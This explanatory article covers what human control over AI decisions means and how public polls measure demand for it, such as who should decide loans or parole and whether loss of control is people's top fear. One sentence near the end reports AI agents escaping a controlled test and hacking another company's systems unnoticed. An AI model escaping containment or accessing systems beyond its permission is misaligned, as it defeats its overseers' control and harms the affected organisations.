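# Human control and oversight in public concern about AI decisions

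## What does it mean for people to control an AI system?

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) means people's ability to decide what AI systems do, to correct or stop them, and to settle certain questions themselves. Engineers, lawyers and psychologists study it, and in recent polls large majorities say they want it. It is harder to say exactly what they want, because people use "control" to describe the situations of a bank customer who wants a person to hear her case, a loan officer who thinks the computer is wrong, and a government that wants to be able to switch off a dangerous system.

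In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the writing on losing control of AI never defines control. They define it as being able to set goals that are plausibly within reach and then reliably achieve them. The goals must also require some effort, so nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway. A lottery player who doesn't cheat isn't in control either, because they can't reliably win. On this view, to ask whether AI is under control, one has to specify who is in control and at what level, since one party can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it.

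Chin and colleagues distinguish individuals, organised groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. For decisions about people, it also helps to distinguish, among individuals, the person a decision is about (the decision subject) from the person who operates the system, because they are seldom the same.

### Four things people call control

The person a decision is about has control to the extent that she has a say in whether and how others use AI on her. She might refuse to let a computer judge her application, ask for a person to judge it instead, or contest the result.

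An operator, such as a loan officer or a nurse, controls a single decision when she can settle the case whatever the AI recommends. This power is called final decision authority, or the final say. She overrides the AI when she replaces its output with her own decision.

Organisations and governments control whole systems. A bank can retrain its credit model or withdraw it, and a regulator can order the bank to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places people in these roles "over the loop". They set objectives and review overall performance, which works at large scale but is slow to reveal harm to individuals.

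Control can also mean humanity's ability to correct or stop very capable AI systems, and "loss of control" means losing that ability. Chin and colleagues find this usage too narrow because people can lose control of things they care about without any AI gaining control of them. For example, a flood of AI-generated fake evidence could overwhelm the courts. Still, the narrow meaning is the usual one in debates about AI risk.

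More control of one kind can mean less of another. A bank that forbids its loan officers to override the model increases its own control over lending by taking control away from the officers.

### One loan application, handled four ways

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank could handle her application in any of these ways.

| Arrangement | What the applicant controls | What the loan officer controls | What the bank and its regulator control |
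|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides alone | Whether to apply, and what she enters on the form | Nothing in this case | The model, its data and the cut-off score |
| The AI decides and she can appeal to a person | Whether a person looks at her case | The outcome, but only if she appeals | The model, and how easy an appeal is |
| The AI recommends and an officer decides | What she tells the officer | The outcome of every case | The model, and how freely officers may disagree with it |
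| The officer decides without AI | What she tells the officer | The outcome of every case | Lending rules, training and audits |

A decision is automated when the AI makes it alone, with no person deciding the particular case. The bank still controls its lending, perhaps more firmly than under any other arrangement, while the applicant has almost no control and the officer has none. If the bank changes the cut-off score, every decision from the next morning on is affected.

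A right of appeal lets a loan applicant challenge a decision that she otherwise couldn't. But the reviewer sees only the cases that applicants bring, and an applicant whom the model wrongly approved for a loan she can't repay is unlikely to appeal.

If the AI recommends and an officer decides, most of the new control goes to the officer, and the applicant still depends on someone else's judgement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a judge in a similar position, who weighs a computer's estimate of an offender's risk of committing another crime alongside legal reasoning and her own knowledge of the case. The officer's actual control depends on whether she has the time, information and freedom to disagree with the recommendation. The line between recommending and deciding can also be unclear. The EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself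 amount to an automated decision.

Having a human make a decision is not the same as giving control to the person it affects. When people say that humans should decide, many of them perhaps picture an officer working without AI. The person affected may find it easier to argue with that officer than with a form, but the officer may also dislike her accent.

None of this has much effect on humanity's control over very capable AI. A credit model that refused everyone over sixty would cause a scandal, but the bank could switch it off the same day.

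### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" if they must act before a decision takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system acts by default while they watch and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

A simple way to tell whether a person makes the decisions or only supervises them is to ask what happens when that person is out sick. Lending stops at a bank where an AI recommends loans and an officer decides, but it continues at one where the AI decides and a supervisor watches. Baum and Laux make the same point with two neighbouring levels on a well-known scale of automation that look almost alike. At the first, the computer acts only if a human approves. At the next, it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time.

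The effect of human control also depends on when people step in. A supervisor who checks the day's refusals before the letters go out can still change the outcome for an individual applicant. In Baum and Laux's scheme, a monthly audit changes only how the system treats later applicants, and a limit the bank sets beforehand, such as a maximum sum for automated loans, shapes decisions that nobody will watch. An appeal fits this scheme awkwardly because the reviewer can reverse the decision, as a person on the loop can, but isn't watching anything until the applicant appeals.

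Sources disagree about which position gives people more control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ranks having a human in the loop as the strongest but slowest arrangement, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy caseload. Baum and Laux go further, arguing that an officer who clicks "approve" all day without thinking is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. They reserve the term "human oversight" for supervision by someone outside the decision process who has the preparation and power to intervene.

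Others use the term more broadly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system, and treats the human in the loop as one common form. The broad sense suits the study of public opinion better because few people who tell a pollster they want human oversight have the finer distinction in mind.

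This looseness does have a drawback. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a typical definition of "human in the loop", which requires only human input "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. Under that definition, even the bank whose AI decides alone might qualify, because a person chose the cut-off score. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, finds the same vagueness in American bills. The human may be involved by default or only on request, and may decide from the start or only hear the appeal.

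AI agents, systems with tools that let them act by running code or sending messages, are moving people from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (on the loop). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

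In early 2026 Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, though the longest 0.1% of its turns lasted more than 45 minutes. By October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, without human intervention, according to company figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These hours, like those in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measure how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. Someone who checks only at the end of such a task has to review a whole series of actions, some of which may already have taken effect.

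### Perceived control and actual control

Actual control is the ability to change what a system does or the consequences of what it does. Perceived control is a person's belief that they have that ability. Psychologists made a similar distinction between objective and subjective control long before today's AI, and Chin and colleagues trace one version of it to Skinner's 1996 work.

People's sense of control over an AI system may not match the control they actually have. If a bank tells an applicant that a person reviews every refusal, she may feel more in control, but she has gained no actual control if the reviewer signs off each refusal without opening the file. Another applicant may have an effective right of appeal without knowing about it.

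People's sense of control over an AI system can easily change even when their actual control does not. In *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026) showed 546 people the same conversation with a chatbot. Some saw a label saying that it contained fabricated information, and others saw a label saying that someone had verified it as accurate. Those who saw the warning rated the chatbot as less controllable, although neither group had any control over it.

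Liu and colleagues measured "perceived controllability", a phrase with two meanings in research. In their study, it means a person's belief that users can control the AI by preventing or correcting problems in its answers. Liang and Du (2026), in *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, use it for the belief that one can cope with the changes AI brings. They surveyed 548 humanities and social science students in China, who rated statements such as "Many AI-related changes affecting my learning and future career are beyond my control." Students who disagreed with this statement scored higher on perceived controllability.

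A translator who corrects every mistake her software makes but expects it to end her career could easily score high on one measure and low on the other. The two measures are also associated with different outcomes. In Liang and Du's survey, students with higher perceived controllability saw AI as less of a threat. In Liu and colleagues' data, people with higher perceived controllability reported more dependence on chatbots, including trouble cutting down their use. Pooling the two results because both measures are called "perceived controllability" would combine measures of different things.

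### Concern, anxiety and threat

Concern about AI is also different from AI anxiety. Pollsters usually measure concern, which is a person's stated judgment that something about AI is worth worrying about. That person may not feel any distress. AI anxiety is fear or unease, and researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires, using items such as Liang and Du's "I feel nervous when I need to use artificial intelligence tools."

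Perceived AI threat is the belief that AI will harm one's own prospects, status or safety. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* distinguishes perceived threat from anxiety about technology because threat concerns expected consequences more than discomfort with the technology itself. Someone can be comfortable using a chatbot and still believe she will lose a job because of it. Among Liang and Du's students, anxiety and perceived threat were modestly correlated, with an estimated coefficient of about 0.3.

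Some scales count loss of control as part of feeling threatened by AI, although it is also supposed to explain that feeling. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) scores "loss of controllability" as one dimension of threat, alongside changes to work, skills and status. A worker who feels less in control automatically gets a higher threat score, so researchers can't use the total to tell whether feeling less in control made her feel threatened. *Suspicious of AI?* uses separate questions on threat, powerlessness and whether AI makes important areas of life uncontrollable.

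### Is control the core of the concern?

According to a popular interpretation of public opinion, control is central to people's worries about AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that across its polls and focus groups, "people worry about who is in control when AI rules the world."

The evidence behind that sentence includes workers who want to benefit from their own ingenuity, young people who see power shifting to employers, and executives who want to own their company's models and data. These are worries about income, bargaining power and property, and they are all about "control" only if the word is used broadly. The same post reports that when voters must choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worries them more, they lean towards economic disruption.

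If losing a job counts as losing control, then so does nearly every other harm, which makes the claim impossible to disprove. That problem remains even if, as the post argues, economic change and the question of who is in charge are linked for workers.

Testing whether concern about AI is about control requires first defining control. If people mainly fear losing control of very capable AI, they should rank that fear above worries about jobs or privacy when a pollster makes them choose. If they mainly want a say in decisions about themselves, a right of appeal should reassure them more than an oversight officer they never meet. If they mainly want to feel in control, giving them that feeling should lower their anxiety even when it gives them no power.

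## Which decisions do people want humans to make?

Pollsters measure the public's wish for control over AI in two main ways. Some ask about final decision authority, meaning who should decide a particular kind of case, such as a loan or a prisoner's release. Others ask about perceived control, or how much control people think they have over AI in their own lives. Hardly anyone wants AI to make serious decisions about people on its own, but people disagree much more about whether AI should help.

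### Who should make the final call

Fewer than one in ten Americans would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% want no AI involved at all. These figures come from the latest round of the Rutgers-led National AI Opinion Monitor, which surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026.

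Others would accept AI as an assistant that doesn't make the final decision, with 34% allowing this for hiring and 26% for parole. Even if 54% rejected AI for parole and as many as 10% would let it decide alone, about a tenth of respondents would be unaccounted for. They may have been unsure or wanted AI to decide under supervision.

The monitor uses a nonprobability sample. PureSpectrum, a market research company, filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region instead of drawing people at random from the population. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the country on these traits and on education, internet use and type of area. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as willingness to answer online surveys.

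The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses, so its figures are a useful check on the Rutgers sample. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults in Pew's February survey use AI chatbots and 24% use them daily. In the Rutgers sample, 72% have used at least one major AI tool and 27% use AI daily. The surveys were five months apart, and "have used a tool" is a looser test than "use chatbots", but the Rutgers sample may still contain too many people who have tried AI. This could easily change the share who want no AI in a decision, which was 45%, but it is unlikely to overturn a result of nine to one.

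### Before and after ChatGPT

Swiss adults were almost as unwilling to let AI decide alone before ChatGPT launched in November 2022 as they were afterwards. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. A survey company filled quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted both samples to resemble the Swiss population, including in education and political orientation.

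Respondents picked the "optimal way" to make seven decisions:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a liability insurance premium from someone's claims history
- granting a loan on the basis of credit history
- diagnosing a patient from medical data
- choosing someone for a job interview from a CV
- stopping a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

The table gives the average share of answers across all seven, so the 25.5% in its top row doesn't mean that a quarter of the Swiss want humans to decide everything.

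| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI, with a human who always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

A human can make the final decision in all of the top three arrangements. Together they drew 90% of answers in 2022 and 92% in 2023, and the small drop in support for AI alone wasn't statistically significant. Demand for human authority hardly changed because it was already close to universal. But support for keeping AI out altogether grew, mostly as support fell for the arrangement in which AI decides and a human checks.

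Loans fall near the middle of the seven decisions. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (a human alone), the average answer for loans rose from 2.55 in 2022 to 2.81 in 2023. The 2022 average was about halfway between a computer deciding with human oversight and a human deciding with a computer's advice, and the 2023 average was closer to the human deciding.

Baumann and colleagues also asked how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system". In 2023, 31.5% of answers rated an AI decision as rather or definitely acceptable, although only 6.7% named AI alone as the best arrangement. Many people will apparently put up with a decision-maker they wouldn't choose. A company could therefore report much higher public support for its hiring software by asking about acceptance than by asking who should decide.

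Acceptance also fell, with the share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rising from 23.9% to 30.1%. The drop in average acceptance was statistically significant in either four or five of the seven scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). Women became significantly less accepting in five scenarios, while men did so only in the one about loans. University graduates stayed about as accepting as before, while people with less education became more critical.

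The survey can't show whether ChatGPT put people off AI, because it compares two samples at two dates and has no comparison group unaffected by the boom. Swiss news coverage of AI tripled over the period, and Baumann and colleagues suspect that stories about biased or fabricating chatbots contributed to the shift in opinion, but they didn't test this. The second round dates from August 2023, and chatbots have changed a good deal since then.

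Before the questions, Baumann and colleagues told respondents to think of systems in use today, such as facial recognition or product recommendations, and to leave aside "unrealistic" machines like HAL 9000. If respondents followed this instruction, fear of a superintelligence can't explain why so few wanted AI to decide alone. The researchers aren't sure everyone did, and they note that calling machines like HAL unrealistic may have made people reluctant to sound worried.

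In both the American and Swiss surveys, fewer than one in ten people would leave these decisions to AI alone. About half of the Americans wanted no AI at all, compared with a quarter of the Swiss. Much of this gap may come from which decisions the surveys asked about, since the Swiss average includes decisions about fake news and insurance premiums. For the most serious Swiss scenarios, about 40% wanted only humans to decide in 2023. The remaining gap could reflect three more years of AI by the time of the American survey, differences between the countries, or the answer options.

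Most evidence from other countries concerns related questions rather than which decisions people want humans to make. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles surveys from more than 30 countries, including a global one by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, under headings such as sentiment, jobs, trust and regulation. A person can trust AI in general and still want a human to read her medical file, so figures on trust don't measure who people think should decide. Baumann and colleagues cite a British survey from before the AI boom in which people saw more benefit than cause for concern. That survey also covered general uses such as virtual assistants, which probably explains some of the difference from the Swiss results. Britain and Switzerland may also differ, and Baumann and colleagues warn against generalising their results to other countries.

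### Stakes and the kind of task

People are more likely to want a human involved when a decision has serious consequences. In the Swiss survey, only about 3% accepted AI without human oversight for stopping a patient's therapy, while around 40% found it entirely acceptable for AI to identify fake news. Prisoner release, therapy and hiring were the least acceptable uses in both rounds of the survey. Hiring's place in this group is a little surprising, because hiring decisions aren't life-threatening and respondents were more willing to accept AI in medical diagnosis.

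ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, reports that 79% want a human to always make the final decision on using lethal force. This is lower than the nine in ten Americans who didn't choose to let AI decide alone on hiring, but it doesn't mean that people care more about human control over hiring. The 79% endorsed a rule, while the nine in ten include everyone who didn't choose AI, even those with no opinion.

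The stakes of a decision don't fully explain whether people want AI involved, though. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked 5,023 adults on Pew's panel in June 2025 whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas. Respondents were most opposed to AI advising people about faith in God, where 73% wanted it to play no role, and judging whether two people could fall in love, where 66% said the same. Yet 70% would give AI at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61% would do so in identifying crime suspects, even though a mistake in either could ruin someone's life.

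One possible reason is that searching is separate from deciding. A program that flags a suspicious claim passes it to an official, and people may assume that the official will investigate before anything happens. But an innocent claimant's payments could stop in the meantime. Support is weaker when the task itself is a judgement about people. Only 33% would give AI any role in selecting jurors, and 27% in deciding how to govern the country.

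Another reason may be that people think some questions have no correct answer for a computer to find. Baumann and colleagues link their results to earlier research in which people trusted algorithms less for subjective tasks. Weather forecasting, where 74% see a role for AI, is much less subjective than faith because a forecast can be checked the next day.

People may also want humans to decide because they expect AI to make worse decisions. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 adults in August 2024 whether AI would do various tasks better than the people whose job it is to do them. Only 10% thought so for parole decisions and 26% for medical diagnoses, the highest share for any task.

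A March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University comes closer to separating the wish for a human from doubts about AI's ability. Pollsters told 1,397 adults that AI could outperform humans at reading medical scans. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that 81% still preferred a combination of human and AI to AI alone. Being told that AI could do better therefore didn't persuade most people to remove the human, but a patient may reasonably expect a human and AI together to catch more than AI alone. To find out whether people would accept worse diagnoses to keep a human, pollsters would have to tell them that the human makes the result less accurate and then ask again.

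### Control over AI in one's own life

Pew asked about people's control over AI in their lives, which is a broader question than who decides a case. Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% of adults think they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, 30% think they have some, and 13% think they have a great deal or quite a bit. Most adults (61%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, while 17% were comfortable with what they had and 21% weren't sure.

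Someone who wants a setting to remove the AI summary from the top of her search results and someone who wants a person to read her job application would both say they want more control, but only the second wants a different decision-maker. A bank therefore can't tell from the 61% figure whether its customers would prefer a right of appeal, a human loan officer or just a clearer form.

These are also measures of perceived control, and people can judge only the AI they notice. In the 2024 surveys, 27% of adults said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, while 79% of AI experts thought that people in the United States did so. If the experts are right, people don't notice much of the AI in their lives, and someone who feels in control may be thinking only of the chatbot on her phone. In the Rutgers monitor, about three-quarters say that employers should disclose when AI evaluates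 workers, companies when it makes decisions about customers, and schools when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagree with any of these requirements. Without disclosure, an applicant doesn't know there is a machine's decision to contest, though disclosure alone gives her no power over the outcome.

The share of people who want more control grew between the two Pew surveys, from 55% in August 2024 to 61% in June 2025. The share who were unsure fell from 26% to 21%, and the share who were comfortable with the control they had fell from 19% to 17%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from people who had been unsure.

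People who know a lot about AI often want more control over it too. McClain and colleagues put the same questions to the US public and to 1,013 AI experts in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 conferences. More control over AI in their own lives was wanted by 57% of the experts and 55% of the public, but 26% of the public weren't sure, compared with only 4% of the experts. Among those who gave a definite answer, 74% of the public and 60% of the experts wanted more control.

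The experts were also twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they had (38% against 19%), and fewer of them felt they had little or none (46% against 59%). Expertise may bring some reassurance, or people who feel at ease with AI may be more likely to go into the field. The results represent only the experts who replied. Among them, 67% of the women wanted more control, compared with 54% of the men.

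Pew's newer surveys measure concern about AI, which has barely changed. In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). The surveys also show that people don't much trust the humans who have control over AI, though someone can distrust a bank and still want a person there to decide on a loan. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

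### Why people use AI every day and still refuse it the final call

The Rutgers figures imply that most people who use AI daily would not let it make decisions such as hiring alone. Daily users make up 27% of adults, and fewer than 10% of adults would let AI make such decisions alone. Even if everyone in that smaller group used AI daily, more than 60% of daily users still wouldn't let it decide alone. The figures don't show whether any daily users hold the stricter view that AI should play no part, because the 27% who use it daily and the roughly 50% who want it kept out could be entirely different people.

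The simplest explanation for the combination is that users normally keep the final say. A woman who asks a chatbot to improve her loan application can ignore its suggestions, try again or close the window. She can do none of these things when the bank's model turns the application down. Her experience with the chatbot gives her little reason to accept having a model make decisions about her. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, makes a similar distinction between using a tool and trusting it fully.

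People also trust AI more for some purposes than others. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American citizens around the start of April, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. Someone with these views could reasonably ask a chatbot how parole works but object to it deciding who gets parole.

People can use AI often without much trust in the information it gives them. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports on a Quinnipiac poll in which 51% of adults used AI for research, up from 37% a year before. Only 21% trusted what AI told them most or almost all of the time, virtually the same as in 2025. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults say their job requires AI, so counting all users as supporters would include people who use it because they have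 to.

There is little evidence that familiarity with AI makes people more willing to let it make decisions. In the Rutgers data, 48% of daily users are worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. In Switzerland, people with better digital skills didn't want significantly less human control once the researchers took education, age and other traits into account. Both findings are indirect, because the Rutgers figures measure worry rather than views on who should decide, and the Swiss result concerns digital skills rather than experience with AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that heavy users and the general public are far apart on AI, so experience may well matter for some attitudes and not for others.

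People may also learn less about AI from using it than they think. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and the average respondent 48%, roughly the score expected from guessing. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults.

People who keep the final say for themselves don't always use it. In a May 2026 poll by Washington AI Network and the research firm Morning Consult, more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer within the past week without checking it. Many of them perhaps had good reason not to check, since a wrong answer about a recipe does little harm. But a similar share had used AI for medical information that week, and some people may have done both.

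## Is loss of control what people fear most about AI?

People can want human control of AI without fearing its loss most. Most people in the Rutgers University survey want a human to have the final say on parole or a loan, and about eight in ten Americans say it is very important to keep AI under human control. But when pollsters make people choose between two dangers, more choose the misuse of AI by other people, or damage to the economy, than AI that acts on its own.

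### Why ratings and choices can disagree

People answering a rating question score one worry at a time, such as AI taking jobs, and can give every worry the top mark. In a forced choice, they say which of two worries is greater.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 80 are somewhat worried that AI will escape human control, and 60 of those 80 are also very worried about jobs. A pollster who counts everyone with any worry will report 80% for escape and 60% for jobs. If the pollster makes the same people choose between the two, 60 will pick jobs, 20 will pick escape and 20 will have no answer. The same opinions therefore put escape 20 points ahead on the first question and 40 points behind on the second.

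A claim about what people fear *most* needs evidence from questions that make them choose between two worries, because ratings only show how widely people share each worry. But a choice doesn't show how strongly people feel, and the result depends on which two worries the pollster pairs. Some people may also choose the danger they think is more likely over the one they think is worse.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, includes both kinds of question. It found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose between two concerns, only 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity, while 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity. The survival question doesn't specify whether the AI acts on its own or is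 used by someone such as a terrorist, so the question format doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a journalist could accurately report from this poll that nearly three-quarters of Americans worry about AI threatening human survival, or that only a third worry mainly about AI acting on its own.

### How control ranks when people rate their worries

The best evidence that control is central comes from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Associated Press's *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, AP-NORC poll finds* (2026). Only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, so respondents weren't simply calling everything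 important.

But about as many people gave protecting workers the same priority. The question also measures what people want from the government, which isn't quite the same as what they fear. People can think a safeguard is extremely important without being afraid that it will fail.

Control ranked lower in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 77% worried about people using AI to stir up political chaos, 71% about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and two-thirds about people giving up relationships for AI companions. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), a summary of the same poll, reports that a similarly high 67% said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately couldn't control.

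An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 separates two meanings of losing control. Respondents judged whether the growth of AI carried a high risk of various harms, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives these results:

| Possible harm | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The elimination of many jobs | 65% |
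| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Almost twice as many people see a high risk of dependence on AI as see a high risk of extinction. Someone who can no longer plan a week's meals without a chatbot has lost some control over her life, though not by force, and a switch that could shut down a dangerous system wouldn't help her.

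Extinction comes last partly because the question asks about risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty might not call that a high risk but could still worry about it, which may be why Quinnipiac's figure for concern is so much larger. The hacking item is harder to interpret because respondents could have pictured either a criminal using an AI tool or an AI acting alone.

### What people choose over loss of control

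When Quinnipiac asked people to choose which worried them more, misuse of AI by people led autonomous agents by 19 points. Other polls with different formats put the two worries in the same order. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

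Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, compared 16 worries about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the rest, which were close together. Scams and authoritarian control involve people using AI against other people, and misinformation often has a human author too.

Economic disruption also ranked above loss of control in the Foundation for American Innovation's polling, but the foundation gives no percentages for this question, so the lead could be small. It also reports that job displacement is voters' second-biggest worry about AI, just behind whether they can trust and rely on the models they use. Unreliability can be a problem of control in a loose sense, but a chatbot can get facts wrong without escaping human control.

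Loss of control therefore trails misuse and the economy, the two worries pollsters have compared it with. It could still come first in a poll that offered all three, because the other two might split the remaining answers. But judging by the Quinnipiac result, probably no more than about a third of respondents would choose it.

A third of the population is still a lot of people, yet researchers rarely asked about this danger until recently. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. They were surprised to find that the empirical research almost never covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. Few older surveys can therefore show whether the fear of losing control of such systems is growing.

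### Are fears about jobs and misuse really fears about control?

The Foundation for American Innovation and others who think control is central can argue that these polls split a single fear about control into several. On this view, a worker whose employer replaces her with AI has lost control of her career, and a fraud victim suffers because the wrong person controls the AI.

The reply is quite convincing for misuse. Someone who fears a dictator with AI is worried about who controls it. Many Americans also distrust the people in charge of AI now. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

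If "control" means having the right people in charge, both of the dangers Quinnipiac offered count as fears about control, and 85% of respondents named one of them. But the two groups need different things. Making AI obey its owner perfectly would reassure people who fear runaway agents, but it would also make AI a better weapon for the dictator the other group fears.

The argument is weaker for jobs. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. He pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. He also says of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He may fear losing his income, having no say in the matter, or both, and a poll that records only "jobs" wouldn't show which.

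Many people worry about AI's effect on jobs in general but not on their own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. The others may be thinking of their children or the country, which is hard to describe as a fear of losing control over one's own life.

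An experiment could test the argument by keeping the harm the same and changing who decides. Researchers could tell half of a sample that a company will use AI to cut a tenth of its jobs and that managers will choose which ones. They would tell the other half that the company will cut the same number, but that workers will vote on which ones and when. If the second group worries less, a lack of control explains part of the fear. If both groups worry equally, the job losses themselves probably matter most.

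Researchers could also ask people to choose between two remedies for losing a job to AI, such as five years of full pay or a smaller payment with a vote on how the employer uses AI. If Theusch chose the full pay, it would be misleading to call his fear a fear about control. Researchers would need to vary the amounts, because almost anyone will give up a vote for enough money.

CBS News reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other respects. All their fears could come from a lack of control, but some people could also be gloomier about AI than others, so the overlap between fears doesn't settle whether a lack of control is behind them.

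Some worries about AI don't seem to be about control. In the 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% worried about how much electricity AI needs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed an AI data centre in their community gave electricity costs as a reason, and 41% gave noise. Someone kept awake by a data centre's hum has no control over it, but would probably be satisfied if the noise stopped.

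These polls show widespread worry about who has power over AI, but none of them tests whether people's other fears come from a lack of control.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change people's minds?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, at first without either company's knowledge. In September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

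If loss of control were the core of public concern, these events should have made opinion noticeably worse. The best evidence comes from pollsters who asked the same question before and after the events. The table combines the two Quinnipiac polls, the September Reuters/Ipsos poll and a later poll of 3,526 registered voters, reported in Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

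| View | Earlier poll | Later poll | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Lange |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | Roughly the same as later (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) | Reuters |
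| The government should not use AI to choose military targets | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (October 2026) | Reuters |

The share expecting more harm than good from AI fell by two points, well within the March poll's margin of error of 3.3 points, and the share expecting more good than harm stayed at 34%. Opinion had soured earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. The agents that broke out of a test in the summer can't explain that change, because pollsters had already measured it in March. The two increases don't prove that worries about jobs turned people against AI.

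Quinnipiac's question is an imperfect test because it asks about day-to-day life. Someone alarmed by AI agents hacking a company could still expect AI to do her more good than harm because it helps her with spreadsheets. The Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control is more relevant, and the answers to it also barely changed. But its two rounds were more than a year apart, so a fall in concern followed by a rise after the incidents would look like no change.

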